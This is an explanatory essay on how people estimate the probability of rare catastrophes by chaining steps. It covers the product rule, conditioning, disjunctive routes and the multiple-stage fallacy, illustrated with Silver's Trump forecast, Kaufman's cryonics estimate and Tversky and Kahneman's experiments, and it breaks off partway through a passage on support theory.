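# Tiny probabilities and chains of steps in arguments about unlikely catastrophes

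## The arguments and the probability theory they use

Some catastrophes have never happened, or have happened too rarely for anyone to estimate their probability by counting past cases. For example, no particle collider has destroyed the Earth, and no AI system has taken control of a country. People have to estimate the probability of such events by reasoning instead, and when they disagree, they tend to use one of two opposed arguments.

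One argument is that a catastrophe is unlikely because it requires many steps. A must happen, then B, then C, and none of these is certain, so multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. With six steps at an even chance each, the result is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people misuse this procedure so often that he named the misuse the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast about Donald Trump's nomination.

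The opposing argument is that no one is accurate enough to call the risk "negligible". Someone who gives an event one chance in a million claims, in effect, that about one in a million such statements would be wrong. Nobody has a record like that for new kinds of disaster, and every model of a complicated system leaves something out. The argument doesn't apply when the odds come from a known process. A lottery company is fully justified in stating odds of one in 14 million, because everyone knows how the draw works. Showing that a critic cannot defend "one in a million" also does not show that the true figure is one in a hundred. People who use the argument therefore often add that a small chance of a huge loss still counts, so the exact figure may not matter much.

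*Probability Models*, a textbook chapter from the University of Toronto, uses the design of a nuclear reactor as an example. Engineers can't call an escape of radioactivity impossible, because every subsystem fails at some time and nobody can rule out a damaging earthquake. They aim for an extremely small probability, such as one escape in a billion years. To reach such a figure, they have to combine the probabilities of many component failures. A sceptic can ask how anyone could know a number like that, and people who live near the reactor can ask whether it is small enough given what an escape would do to them.

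### The product rule

Conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. Rearranging that definition gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and applying it again for a further event gives the rule for three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule extends to any number of steps, with each probability conditional on all the steps before it. For example, the chance that the king of spades is on top of a shuffled pack of 52 cards is 1/52. If it is, 51 cards remain, so the chance that the jack of spades is second is 1/51. If both cards are in those places, the chance that the five of spades is third is 1/50. The chance of all three is the product of these probabilities, 1 in 132,600.

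This rule is exact and uncontroversial. The mistake is to multiply P(A) × P(B) × P(C), the probability of each step taken by itself. That shortcut gives the right answer if the steps are independent, meaning that learning that some of them happened does not change the probability of the others. Coin flips are independent, so the chance of heads and then tails is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the chance of tails is still 50 per cent after ten tails in a row. But each card dealt from a pack changes the probabilities for the next one. EECS 70's *Conditional Probability*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a dealer who turns up ten red cards in a row from a full pack. That leaves 16 red cards among 42, so the chance of another red one has dropped from 50 per cent to 38.

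Steps can also make one another more likely, and this possibility matters most in arguments about catastrophe. The University of Washington's *Independence + Chain Rule* (2026), a lecture for computer science students, illustrates this with a game. A player rolls a fair die, then flips a coin twice. If the roll is odd, she uses a fair coin, and if it is even, she uses one that lands heads 85 per cent of the time. Before anyone sees the die, the chance of heads on either flip is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.675. The chance of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.85² = 0.486, which is higher than the 0.456 obtained by squaring 0.675, because a first head is evidence that the player has the biased coin. After a first head, the chance of a second is 0.72.

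The gap between 0.456 and 0.486 is small, but it grows with the number of steps. If the player flips her coin ten times, the unconditional product for ten heads is about 2 per cent, while the correct figure is about 9.9 per cent. The product is too low by a factor of about five, even though each of the ten inputs was a good estimate of the chance of heads on that flip.

The same mistake played a part in an English murder trial. A jury convicted Sally Clark of killing her two infants after a medical expert testified about how often cot deaths occur. He squared a published estimate for families like hers, roughly 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. Peter Green, president of the Royal Statistical Society, called the calculation invalid in the society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002). Squaring would be right only if cot deaths arose independently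 within families. The expert had offered no evidence that they did, and there were strong reasons to doubt it, because unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely after a first. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

Figures in the Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case* show roughly how large the error was. The article puts the probability of a first cot death at 1 in 1,300 and of a second, after a first, at 1 in 100. Multiplying them gives 1 in 130,000, a probability about 560 times the one the jury heard. Some of the difference comes from the higher first figure, but most comes from the second, for which the expert had used 1 in 8,500.

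Dependence between steps can also make the product of their unconditional probabilities too high. The probability of drawing ten red cards in a row from a shuffled deck is about 1 in 3,000, but multiplying ten halves gives 1 in 1,024. So the fact that a critic multiplied unconditional probabilities does not show that the answer was too low, unless there is also reason to think that the early steps, if they happened, would make the later ones more likely.

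### Alternative routes

Even a correctly conditioned product gives only the probability that all the listed steps happen. If the disaster can happen without one of them, its probability is higher than the product.

When routes exclude one another, their probabilities add. If tomorrow's weather at eleven o'clock will be rain (40 per cent), snow (15 per cent) or clear, the chance of rain or snow is 55 per cent. When routes can occur together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap more than once. The University of Waterloo's *Probability Rules and Conditional Probability* gives students the exercise of finding the flaw in adding 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 to get a 50 per cent chance of at least one six in three rolls of a die. The correct chance is 42 per cent, and the same method would make a six certain in six rolls.

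The EA Forum, a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, has standard names for the two kinds of model. The forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions to all hold, so its probability can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the probability can be no lower than that of the most likely condition. Real disasters usually combine the two structures. Suppose that a disaster happens if C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. C1 has a probability of 0.3, C2 has a probability of 0.5 given C1, and C3 has a probability of 0.1 and is independent of the other two. The probability that C1 and C2 both hold is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Including C3 raises the probability of disaster to 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.235, which is more than 50% higher.

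That last calculation started with the case where no disaster happens. This case is itself a chain of steps, because every route to disaster has to fail. The University of Washington lecture gives an example with three independent factory alarms, which go off with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. All three sound with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. At least one sounds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. With the same three probabilities, a disaster is very unlikely if it requires all of the alarms and likely if any one of them is enough.

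An alarmed forecaster can therefore make the reverse of the sceptic's mistake. A forum writer using the name TFD pointed out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that a long list of alternatives, each a little overestimated, makes almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance of disaster. If the right figure for each was 2 per cent, the total should have been 18 per cent. TFD adds that people rarely write this calculation down and instead say that the case for something "is disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit and harder to check than a sceptic's explicit product.

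Conditioning matters on this side as well. If tails stands for a disaster in the example of the player with ten flips, then ten heads means getting through safely. The unconditional calculation gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one disaster, but the correct figure is about 90 per cent, because each safe flip is evidence that she holds the safer coin. Likewise, a government that has closed off one route to a catastrophe may be the sort that closes off the next, and a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of escape as if they were independent will make survival look too improbable.

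### Exact paths and kinds of event

Almost everything that happens is also improbable in a harmless sense. A bridge player receives 13 cards from a pack of 52. The product rule gives the chance that she receives a particular hand named in advance. Her first card must be one of the 13 named (13/52), her second one of the remaining 12 (12/51), and so on down to 1/40. Each factor is exact and correctly conditional on the earlier cards, and the product is 1 in 635,013,559,600. Schultz notes in *Understanding the Math Behind Bridge* that dealing that many hands at one a minute would take over a million years. Yet every deal gives her some hand, and that hand had the same tiny probability beforehand.

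Bayesian Spectacles' *Einstein's Riddle* reprints a remark by the statistician Persi Diaconis, who illustrated the point with a field of grass. A person who reaches down will touch some blade, though the chance of touching that particular blade was tiny. Card players do not notice that each exact hand they are dealt was also very unlikely, because most hands look alike to them. A hand of thirteen spades is no less likely than any other exact hand, as Econlib's *selective coincidences* explains, but it is unbeatable, so people remember it and forget the others.

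A player usually wants to know the chance of a kind of hand. Bridge players call a hand with no card higher than a nine a Yarborough, and Williams College's *Unlucky in Cards* (1999) puts the odds against one at about 1,827 to 1. The pack has 32 cards of nine or below, which can form 347,373,600 different 13-card hands. Each of those exact hands has a probability of 1 in 635 billion, and because they are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 1 in 1,828. A Yarborough is therefore hundreds of millions of times as probable as any one of the exact hands that count as one.

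Disputes about catastrophe are usually about a kind of event, rather than one specific way it could happen. Residents near a reactor want to know whether radioactivity will escape, and it matters little to them whether the cause is a particular valve sticking on a particular night. An analyst can make the valve story as improbable as she likes by specifying the pump, the operator and the hour, but these details don't make the reactor any safer. A list of steps bears on the probability of the kind of event only to the extent that the event requires those steps, or the analyst has added up the probabilities of the other ways it could happen.

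Small probabilities can still be informative. A player dealt thirteen spades may reasonably suspect the dealer, even though a fair shuffle is as likely to produce that hand as any other specific hand, because a cheat is far more likely than a fair shuffle to produce it. The Royal Statistical Society made the same point about the deaths of Sally Clark's children. Two cot deaths in one family are very unlikely, but two murders may be even less likely, and the jury needed to compare the two explanations. Saying that every event is improbable also doesn't answer someone who argues, before an event has happened, that a whole kind of event is rare.

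### Expected value

Deciding what to do about a risk requires considering both its probability and how much is at stake. Expected value combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The University of Toronto chapter uses the example of a lottery in which a player wins by matching six numbers out of 49, a chance of 1 in 13,983,816. With a jackpot of $10 million, a ticket returns about 72 cents on average, so a buyer who pays $1 loses an average of 28 cents. If the winner did not have to share, the average return would exceed the ticket price once the jackpot passed about $14 million. But a large jackpot draws more buyers and makes sharing more likely, so the bet is probably still unattractive.

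The same arithmetic applies to losses. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify considerable expense in any other field of safety. A one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death. Both probabilities are too small to grasp intuitively, and most people would call either negligible, but the expected deaths give a good reason to act on the first and almost none to act on the second.

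The demand for accuracy has the most force when probabilities are tiny. Someone who dismisses a risk because its probability is one in a trillion has to know that it is not one in a million, which is hard to know about something that has never happened. Anyone urging action on grounds of expected value also needs a probability, and pointing out that nobody can prove the risk is negligible does not provide one. A large enough loss cannot make up for the missing probability, because if it could, people could win the argument by describing a worse disaster. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about a tiny chance of an enormous loss, raises this difficulty.

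## Donald Trump's nomination: six stages and a 2 per cent chance

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 per cent. Trump was leading the polls. Silver's article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages he had to survive: the free-for-all of the early campaign, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, delegate accumulation, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each, which comes to about 1.6 per cent for all six.

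Silver raised his estimate slowly. In November he wrote that Trump's chance was above zero but considerably below 20 per cent, and in December he added a note to the August article saying that the hardest hurdles were still to come, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Morris's *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016) puts his estimate in early January at 12 or 13 per cent. Bettors raised their estimates faster. SBC News' *Betfair* (2016) reports that someone had backed Trump at 339 to 1 on the Betfair exchange in February 2015. By mid-January 2016, before anyone had voted, the odds implied a 34 per cent chance, the highest of any candidate, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite to win the GOP*. By 25 February the figure was 71 per cent (Fortune, 2016). His last rivals, Ted Cruz and John Kasich, dropped out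 in early May.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on the multiple-stage fallacy around mid-March, when Trump had passed four of the six stages and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74 per cent. Silver's method, with two stages left and an even chance at each, would have put it at 25 per cent. Yudkowsky concedes that a low forecast in August might not have been crazy, since Trump surprised a lot of people. He objects to Silver's use of stages, and the gap between 25 and 74 per cent is better evidence for that objection than the nomination itself.

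The 74 per cent applied only at one moment, though. Athavaley (2016), in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*, reported that Trump's price on PredictIt, another prediction market, fell from 67 per cent to 44 per cent in the week to 1 April. Trump had passed the same four stages at both prices. So the chance of passing the last two stages, given the first four, depended on how the first four had gone and who was still running, and was not a fixed number that Silver could have looked up. But even the lower price was well above 25 per cent.

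### The three faults

Yudkowsky thinks forecasts like this usually go wrong in three ways: the forecaster conditions too little on the earlier stages, overlooks alternative routes, and gives every stage a middling probability.

Yudkowsky puts the failure to condition on earlier stages first. He suggests that Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already survived months of scrutiny and come through the early votes. Yudkowsky doubts that knowing the rule is enough to prevent this mistake, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they watch it happen. He offers no experiment to support that claim, but it is plausible, and it would explain how a professional statistician could make the mistake.

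If Silver had kept his even chances for each of the first four stages and used the market's 74 per cent for the last two combined, his forecast would still have been only 4.6 per cent. He later said that he should have started at 10 to 12 per cent, a claim that Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). Six equally likely stages would each need a probability of about 70 per cent to produce that figure. So if Silver's later figure is right, his probabilities for the early stages were also too low.

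Betting odds suggest that alternative routes mattered a little in Silver's case, though Yudkowsky did not think they mattered much. On 1 April, bettors on PredictIt put the chance of a brokered convention, one that opens with no candidate holding a majority of delegates, at 69 per cent, according to TradeArabia's *Trump's nomination chances drop* (2016). That left 31 per cent for an ordinary convention. Trump's chance of nomination stood at 44 per cent, so at least 13 points of it must have come from cases where he fell short of a majority and won anyway. If "delegate accumulation" meant winning a majority, he could therefore fail that stage and still be nominated. Trump ultimately collected enough delegates before the convention to avoid a fight there, so success at the fifth stage also got him through the sixth.

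Middling probabilities can each seem reasonable, even generous, and still multiply to a figure that is far too low. A forecaster who gives each of ten stages a probability of 0.8 ends up at 11 per cent. If the right figure for each was 0.95, the answer should have been 60 per cent. The forecaster also chooses the number of stages. If she splits each of the ten in two and, feeling no surer about a half than about a whole, gives each half 0.8, her answer drops to about 1 per cent, though she has learned nothing new. To keep it at 11 per cent, she would have to give each half about 0.89. Whether people make that adjustment is a question for experiments.

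Yudkowsky thinks readers who have learned to fear overconfidence are especially prone to this. For Trump to be at 74 per cent in March, his chances at the last two stages had to be something like 90 per cent and 80 per cent. Without a market to point to, anyone who gave those numbers would have been told that things people call 90 per cent likely happen much less often than that. But a forecaster who refuses to go above 80 per cent on any stage, and then multiplies the stages together, ends up very confident that the event won't happen.

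### A candidate who may be strong or weak

An example shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 0.9 chance of passing each of six stages, and a weak one has a 0.1 chance. Each stage on its own then has a 0.5 chance, the average of the two. Multiplying the six 0.5 chances together gives 1.6 per cent, Silver's number.

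The right calculation deals with the two cases separately and averages them:

(0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2 = (0.531441 + 0.000001) / 2 = 0.266

The chance is about 27 per cent, seventeen times the naive answer. The product rule gives the same result if the forecaster updates after each stage, as in the earlier biased-coin example. A weak candidate rarely passes even one stage, so passing one is strong evidence that a candidate isn't weak.

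| Stages already passed | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.90 |

The probabilities in the right-hand column multiply to 27 per cent. Only the first stage has a 50 per cent chance. Once the candidate has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 81 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the naive method. The 81 per cent is close to the market's 74 per cent for Trump, but the inputs are invented, so the match is not evidence about the real campaign.

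The same model can also produce a forecast as low as Silver's without any mistake. If the forecaster gives the candidate only a 4 per cent chance of being strong, his chance of the nomination is 0.04 × 0.53, or about 2 per cent. If he passes four stages anyway, she should conclude that he was almost certainly strong all along, and put his chance of passing the last two at 81 per cent. Someone could therefore have consistently given Trump 2 per cent in August and over 70 per cent in March, but not if she had reached the 2 per cent by giving him an even chance at every stage.

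### Applying the stages to all seventeen candidates

A simple way to check a method like Silver's is to apply it to everyone else in the race. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, a note from the New England Complex Systems Institute, point out that all 17 original candidates had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in the early states, and so on to the convention. If every candidate has a 50 per cent chance at each of the six stages, each has a 1.6 per cent chance of winning the nomination, and the chances for the whole field add up to 27 per cent. But somebody has to win, so the total should be very nearly 100 per cent, and the average candidate's chance should be about 6 per cent. With six equal stages, that average requires a chance of about 62 per cent at each stage.

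The check is better at exposing the problem with the method than at showing what Trump's probability should have been. Silver could have replied, without contradiction, that Trump faced special difficulties, and that his 2 per cent left 98 per cent to share among the other 16 candidates, or about 6 per cent each. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam answer that Trump was ahead in the polls, so if anything his rivals faced the harder task. His lead is a reason to put his chance above the average, but it is separate evidence that the arithmetic doesn't supply.

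They also distinguish two reasons why one success makes the next more likely. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage, such as popularity, tends to help in the others. Winning a stage also improves the candidate's chances in later ones, an effect campaign reporters call momentum. The strong-or-weak example includes only the first effect, since the candidate's strength never changes. Momentum would further raise the later probabilities for a candidate who keeps winning. Nobody knows how strongly the stages depend on each other, and the authors think this dependence could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

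### What the case does not prove

Trump's nomination doesn't show that the 2 per cent forecast was wrong, because events with a 2 per cent chance happen one time in fifty, and anyone who forecasts enough elections will see a few. The nomination is some evidence against the forecast, since a forecaster who said 12 per cent had given the actual outcome six times the probability, but a single race can't provide much stronger evidence than that.

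Morris and Wang disagree about how far Silver should have foreseen Trump's nomination. Morris reports Silver's own account, in which FiveThirtyEight had no statistical model behind its early numbers and turned subjective odds into percentages, giving a false impression of precision. A proper model would have had little to work with, because the present nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. Morris concludes that nobody can predict events like this one. Wang is less forgiving, and argues in *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that the polls showed Trump was a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that FiveThirtyEight's reluctance to back down looked like motivated reasoning. The January betting supports him. But Wang also allows that in July Trump's support might have been short-lived, so his criticism counts more against the January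 estimate of 12 or 13 per cent than against the August estimate of 2 per cent.

Another, more basic objection to calling multiple-stage reasoning a "fallacy" is that the product rule is a theorem. If a product comes out too low, then either one of the inputs is too low or the event did not need one of the stages. A commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the name could mean either that breaking an event into stages is a mistake or that people who do so tend to make certain mistakes. Yudkowsky's reasons support only the second, weaker claim, but he goes further, saying that he has never used this style of reasoning and recommending that nobody else use it either.

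Another commenter passed on a recollection from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, that its best forecasters used the method all the time. That is an anecdote, but so is Silver's forecast. The name has become a convenient rebuttal, and *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* uses it against a blogger who had split the case for AI catastrophe into five stages and got a low number. A critic needs to say which of the five probabilities is too low, or how the catastrophe could happen without one of the stages, rather than just point out that the blogger multiplied five numbers.

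### Kaufman's odds of revival

Yudkowsky considered Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, a worse offender than Silver, and Kaufman replied. Kaufman had tried to work out whether to sign up for cryonics, which means paying a company to freeze him after death in the hope that someone could later revive him, probably as a computer program. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he wrote that people he knew had guessed at chances of success from 1 in 2 to less than one in a million, without giving reasons. Cryonics would cost him about $300 a year, and he would have paid about $10,000 a year if it were certain to work, so he needed a chance of at least 1 in 33.

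Kaufman listed 31 ways to fail, in four groups. The version he posted on the forum LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), gives his figures:

| Group | Ways to fail | Largest single risks | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | The process doesn't preserve everything (50%) | 86% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | Everyone dies; his company goes out of business; "other" (30% each) | 80% |
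| Being revived | 10 | Nobody develops the technology to read the brain (50%) | 93% |
| Anything else | 1 | "Other" (5%) | 5% |

The chance that none of these things went wrong was 1 in 567, far lower than he needed. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. He said it contained the first two faults at great length and encouraged the third.

The charge about conditioning is wrong as stated. Kaufman's footnote says that each guess assumes everything above it on the list has gone right. His figure for the cryonics company failing, for example, covers only worlds in which society has not collapsed. He made the same point in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed it because it was in a footnote. He accepted, though, that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes and then update on it fully. A commenter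 on Yudkowsky's essay gave a good example. Kaufman's first two groups leave him with about a 3 per cent chance of being frozen and staying frozen. If that happened, something surprising must have gone right. Perhaps cryonics had become big and successful, which would make someone much more likely to develop the technology for revival.

Kaufman probably did underestimate that effect, but it would not have changed his decision. Even if revival were certain for anyone who stayed frozen, which would remove the whole 93 per cent risk, his total would rise to about 1 in 38, still slightly short of 1 in 33.

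Kaufman asked which alternative routes he was supposed to have left out. Someone might repair and revive the physical body, but he put this under 0.1 per cent because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. His whole estimate was only 0.18 per cent, so a separate route at 0.1 per cent would raise it by more than half. However, he seems to have meant the chance of that one step succeeding, in which case the other steps would make the route even less likely. Either way, the total stays far below 3 per cent, so leaving out this route barely affects his conclusion.

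Middling probabilities had a larger effect. Each group included a line for "other" failures, to which Kaufman gave 35, 30, 40 and 5 per cent. Together these imply a 74 per cent chance that something he hadn't thought of would ruin the plan. Deleting all four raises the estimate from 1 in 567 to 1 in 147. Kaufman admitted that this was a problem with his first version and said he had fixed it in a later one. He denied looking for extra stages. He had wanted cryonics to work, and he had settled on his 1-in-33 threshold before he built the model.

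A better example of the fault is in *Cryonics Probabilties*, a spreadsheet in which Kaufman collected other people's estimates. The economist Robin Hanson's estimate has ten steps. He gave 0.5 to one of them and 0.8 to each of the other nine, from the survival of civilisation to the quality of the freezing, and got 1 in 15 overall. It would be a coincidence if nine such different questions had the same answer. If he had used 0.9 for each of the nine, he would have got about 1 in 5.

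Kaufman defended the general approach by pointing to website owners, who routinely estimate how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step. He says these estimates do fairly well, and much better than a guess at the overall rate. But website owners can count the people at each step, whereas Kaufman had no counts to support his guesses about cryonics. The website counts are also automatically conditional, because only people who passed the earlier steps reach a later one.

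There is no outcome to check Kaufman's estimate against, so the closest substitute is other forecasters' estimates for the question as a whole. *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, reports that 436 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 5.8 per cent chance that someone who dies today and gets frozen will be successfully revived. That question leaves out anything that could prevent the freezing. If Kaufman's estimate leaves it out too, it becomes about 1 in 375, roughly a twentieth of the Metaculus figure. The same forecasters gave around 30 per cent in 2021, so their figure isn't a very stable benchmark either.

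In December 2012, on a bus back from New York, Kaufman talked five people through a revised list of 24 questions, and he recorded their answers in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012). Everyone considered the same steps and was told to assume that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their estimates of the overall chance of success were 65, 20, 11, 4 and 2 per cent, and Kaufman's own was 1 in 1,500. A long list of steps evidently doesn't lead everyone to a tiny probability. Kelly, the most optimistic passenger, must have given each step an average chance of more than 98 per cent.

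The list also showed where they disagreed. Kaufman had become much more pessimistic about whether present freezing methods preserve enough of the brain, after reading a neuroscientist who argued that freezing destroys details of the connections between brain cells beyond any possible repair. He now put the chance of failure on that question at 95 per cent, while the others' estimates ranged from 0 to 60. Ben, the passenger closest to him overall, said 33. Replacing Kaufman's figure with Ben's changes the result from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 110. Most of the gap between the two men therefore came from this one question, on which they could look for evidence.

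## Experiments on judging an event whole and in parts

A forecaster who splits a step in two should give each half a higher probability than the whole step had, but if she splits a route to the event in two, she should give each half a lower one. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether people make these adjustments. People mostly don't, or don't adjust enough, but splitting an event can either raise or lower their estimates.

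### The conjunction fallacy

Two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect this rule. They described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination and social justice. The students had to choose the more probable of two statements, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people make it because they judge how well each statement fits the description, and the mention of feminism makes the second statement fit better.

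The students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case their answer would not break the rules of probability. So the two psychologists tried other wordings. They asked 75 students to rate the chance that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered students a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two statements, 56 per cent bet on the feminist bank teller. The error was less common among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent of whom made it. When the question gave only Linda's age and sex instead of her full description, almost everyone answered correctly.

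Medical knowledge did not prevent this error. Two groups of hospital doctors, 103 in all, ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the options included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five problems like this, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone. They had not misread the question, since 60 of the 62 doctors whom the researchers asked said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

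The experiments closest to arguments about catastrophe used short scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland that year. A few months earlier, 245 students had answered similar questions about other events, including a flood. Each person saw only one version of a question and chose an answer from a scale from "less than 0.01 per cent" to "50 per cent or more". The figures below are geometric means, a kind of average that suits numbers of very different sizes.

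| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: dramatic price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 (cause: Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

In each pair, the more detailed event got the higher estimate, although it can't be more probable. In the Poland pair, the higher estimate was about 3.4 times the other.

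In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that separate groups have an advantage, because people who never saw the longer statement had no reason to read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion". But this design does not rule out another explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge the two together, and that the conditional figure raises their answer. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2 per cent chance, and a suspension a 20 per cent chance if there is an invasion. Her estimate for both should be 0.4 per cent, but if she has the 20 per cent in mind, she will probably give a higher one. Asking her for each step separately and multiplying would remove this mistake.

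The forecasters' answers were inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which group was wrong. The 0.47 per cent may have been too high because the story was persuasive, or the 0.14 per cent may have been too low because people who saw only "suspension" did not think of Poland. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened in 1983, but both groups had said that a suspension was very unlikely, so the outcome doesn't show which estimate was better.

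In *Burdensome Details*, an essay that predates the one on the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky blames the forecasters' mistake on the added detail. He says they should have recoiled from the word "and" and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. He recommends adding up the improbability of each detail in bits, where one bit means a chance of one half and four bits mean one in sixteen. Two such details together come to five bits, or one in 32. Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so he was recommending a two-stage version of the method that he later told people never to use. The advice may still be consistent, because the earlier essay is about people who tend to believe a vivid story too readily when they never break it down, while the later one is about people who may believe it too little after breaking it into, say, ten steps and giving each a cautious number.

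The two mistakes can also combine in a safety assessment. An engineer may describe one accident at a plant in great detail and correctly give it a one-in-a-million chance. The detail lowers the accident's probability but also makes it sound like the most likely way for the plant to fail. A reader may then wrongly conclude that the plant is safe because even its most likely accident is very improbable.

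According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors, including the conjunction fallacy, can be eliminated by asking about frequencies. Asking for percentages, which are close to frequencies, may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. Even if Gigerenzer is right, his remedy is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past cases to count.

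### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. Its main branches were a flat battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a tree that lacked several of these branches.

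If the removed branches accounted for 40 of the 100 cases, "all other problems" should have grown by 40. People who weren't mechanics barely adjusted their estimates. Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimates for "all other problems" grew by only about half as much as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found the same pattern among participants with varying knowledge of the subject. Those who knew more were less biased and more accurate, but they still did not fully adjust.

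Overlooking alternative routes was one of the three faults that Yudkowsky found in Silver's forecast, and this experiment is good evidence that people do overlook them. It didn't test whether people underestimate the risk of failure, because everyone knew that the car wouldn't start, and the estimates had to add up to 100 whichever tree they saw. An engineer assessing a new reactor has no fixed total to divide. If she adds up the branches she can think of and allows too little for "other", her total will be too low. It would take a different experiment to find out whether people underestimate totals in this way, and by how much.

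Fischhoff and colleagues also split some branches in two, and people judged those problems more important than when each appeared as a single branch. One possible reason is that people start by dividing the cases roughly evenly among the branches and then adjust too little. With seven equal branches, each would get about 14 cases, so a problem that takes up two branches would start with about 28. The person drawing the tree can therefore change people's judgments without adding any information about cars.

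### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general explanation of results like these in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident". The longer description tends to get the higher estimate, presumably because it brings to mind accidents that the shorter one doesn't.

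The theory expresses this with a quantity called support, written s, which measures how much evidence comes to mind for a description. If H is the description someone is judging and A is the alternative to it, then:

judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

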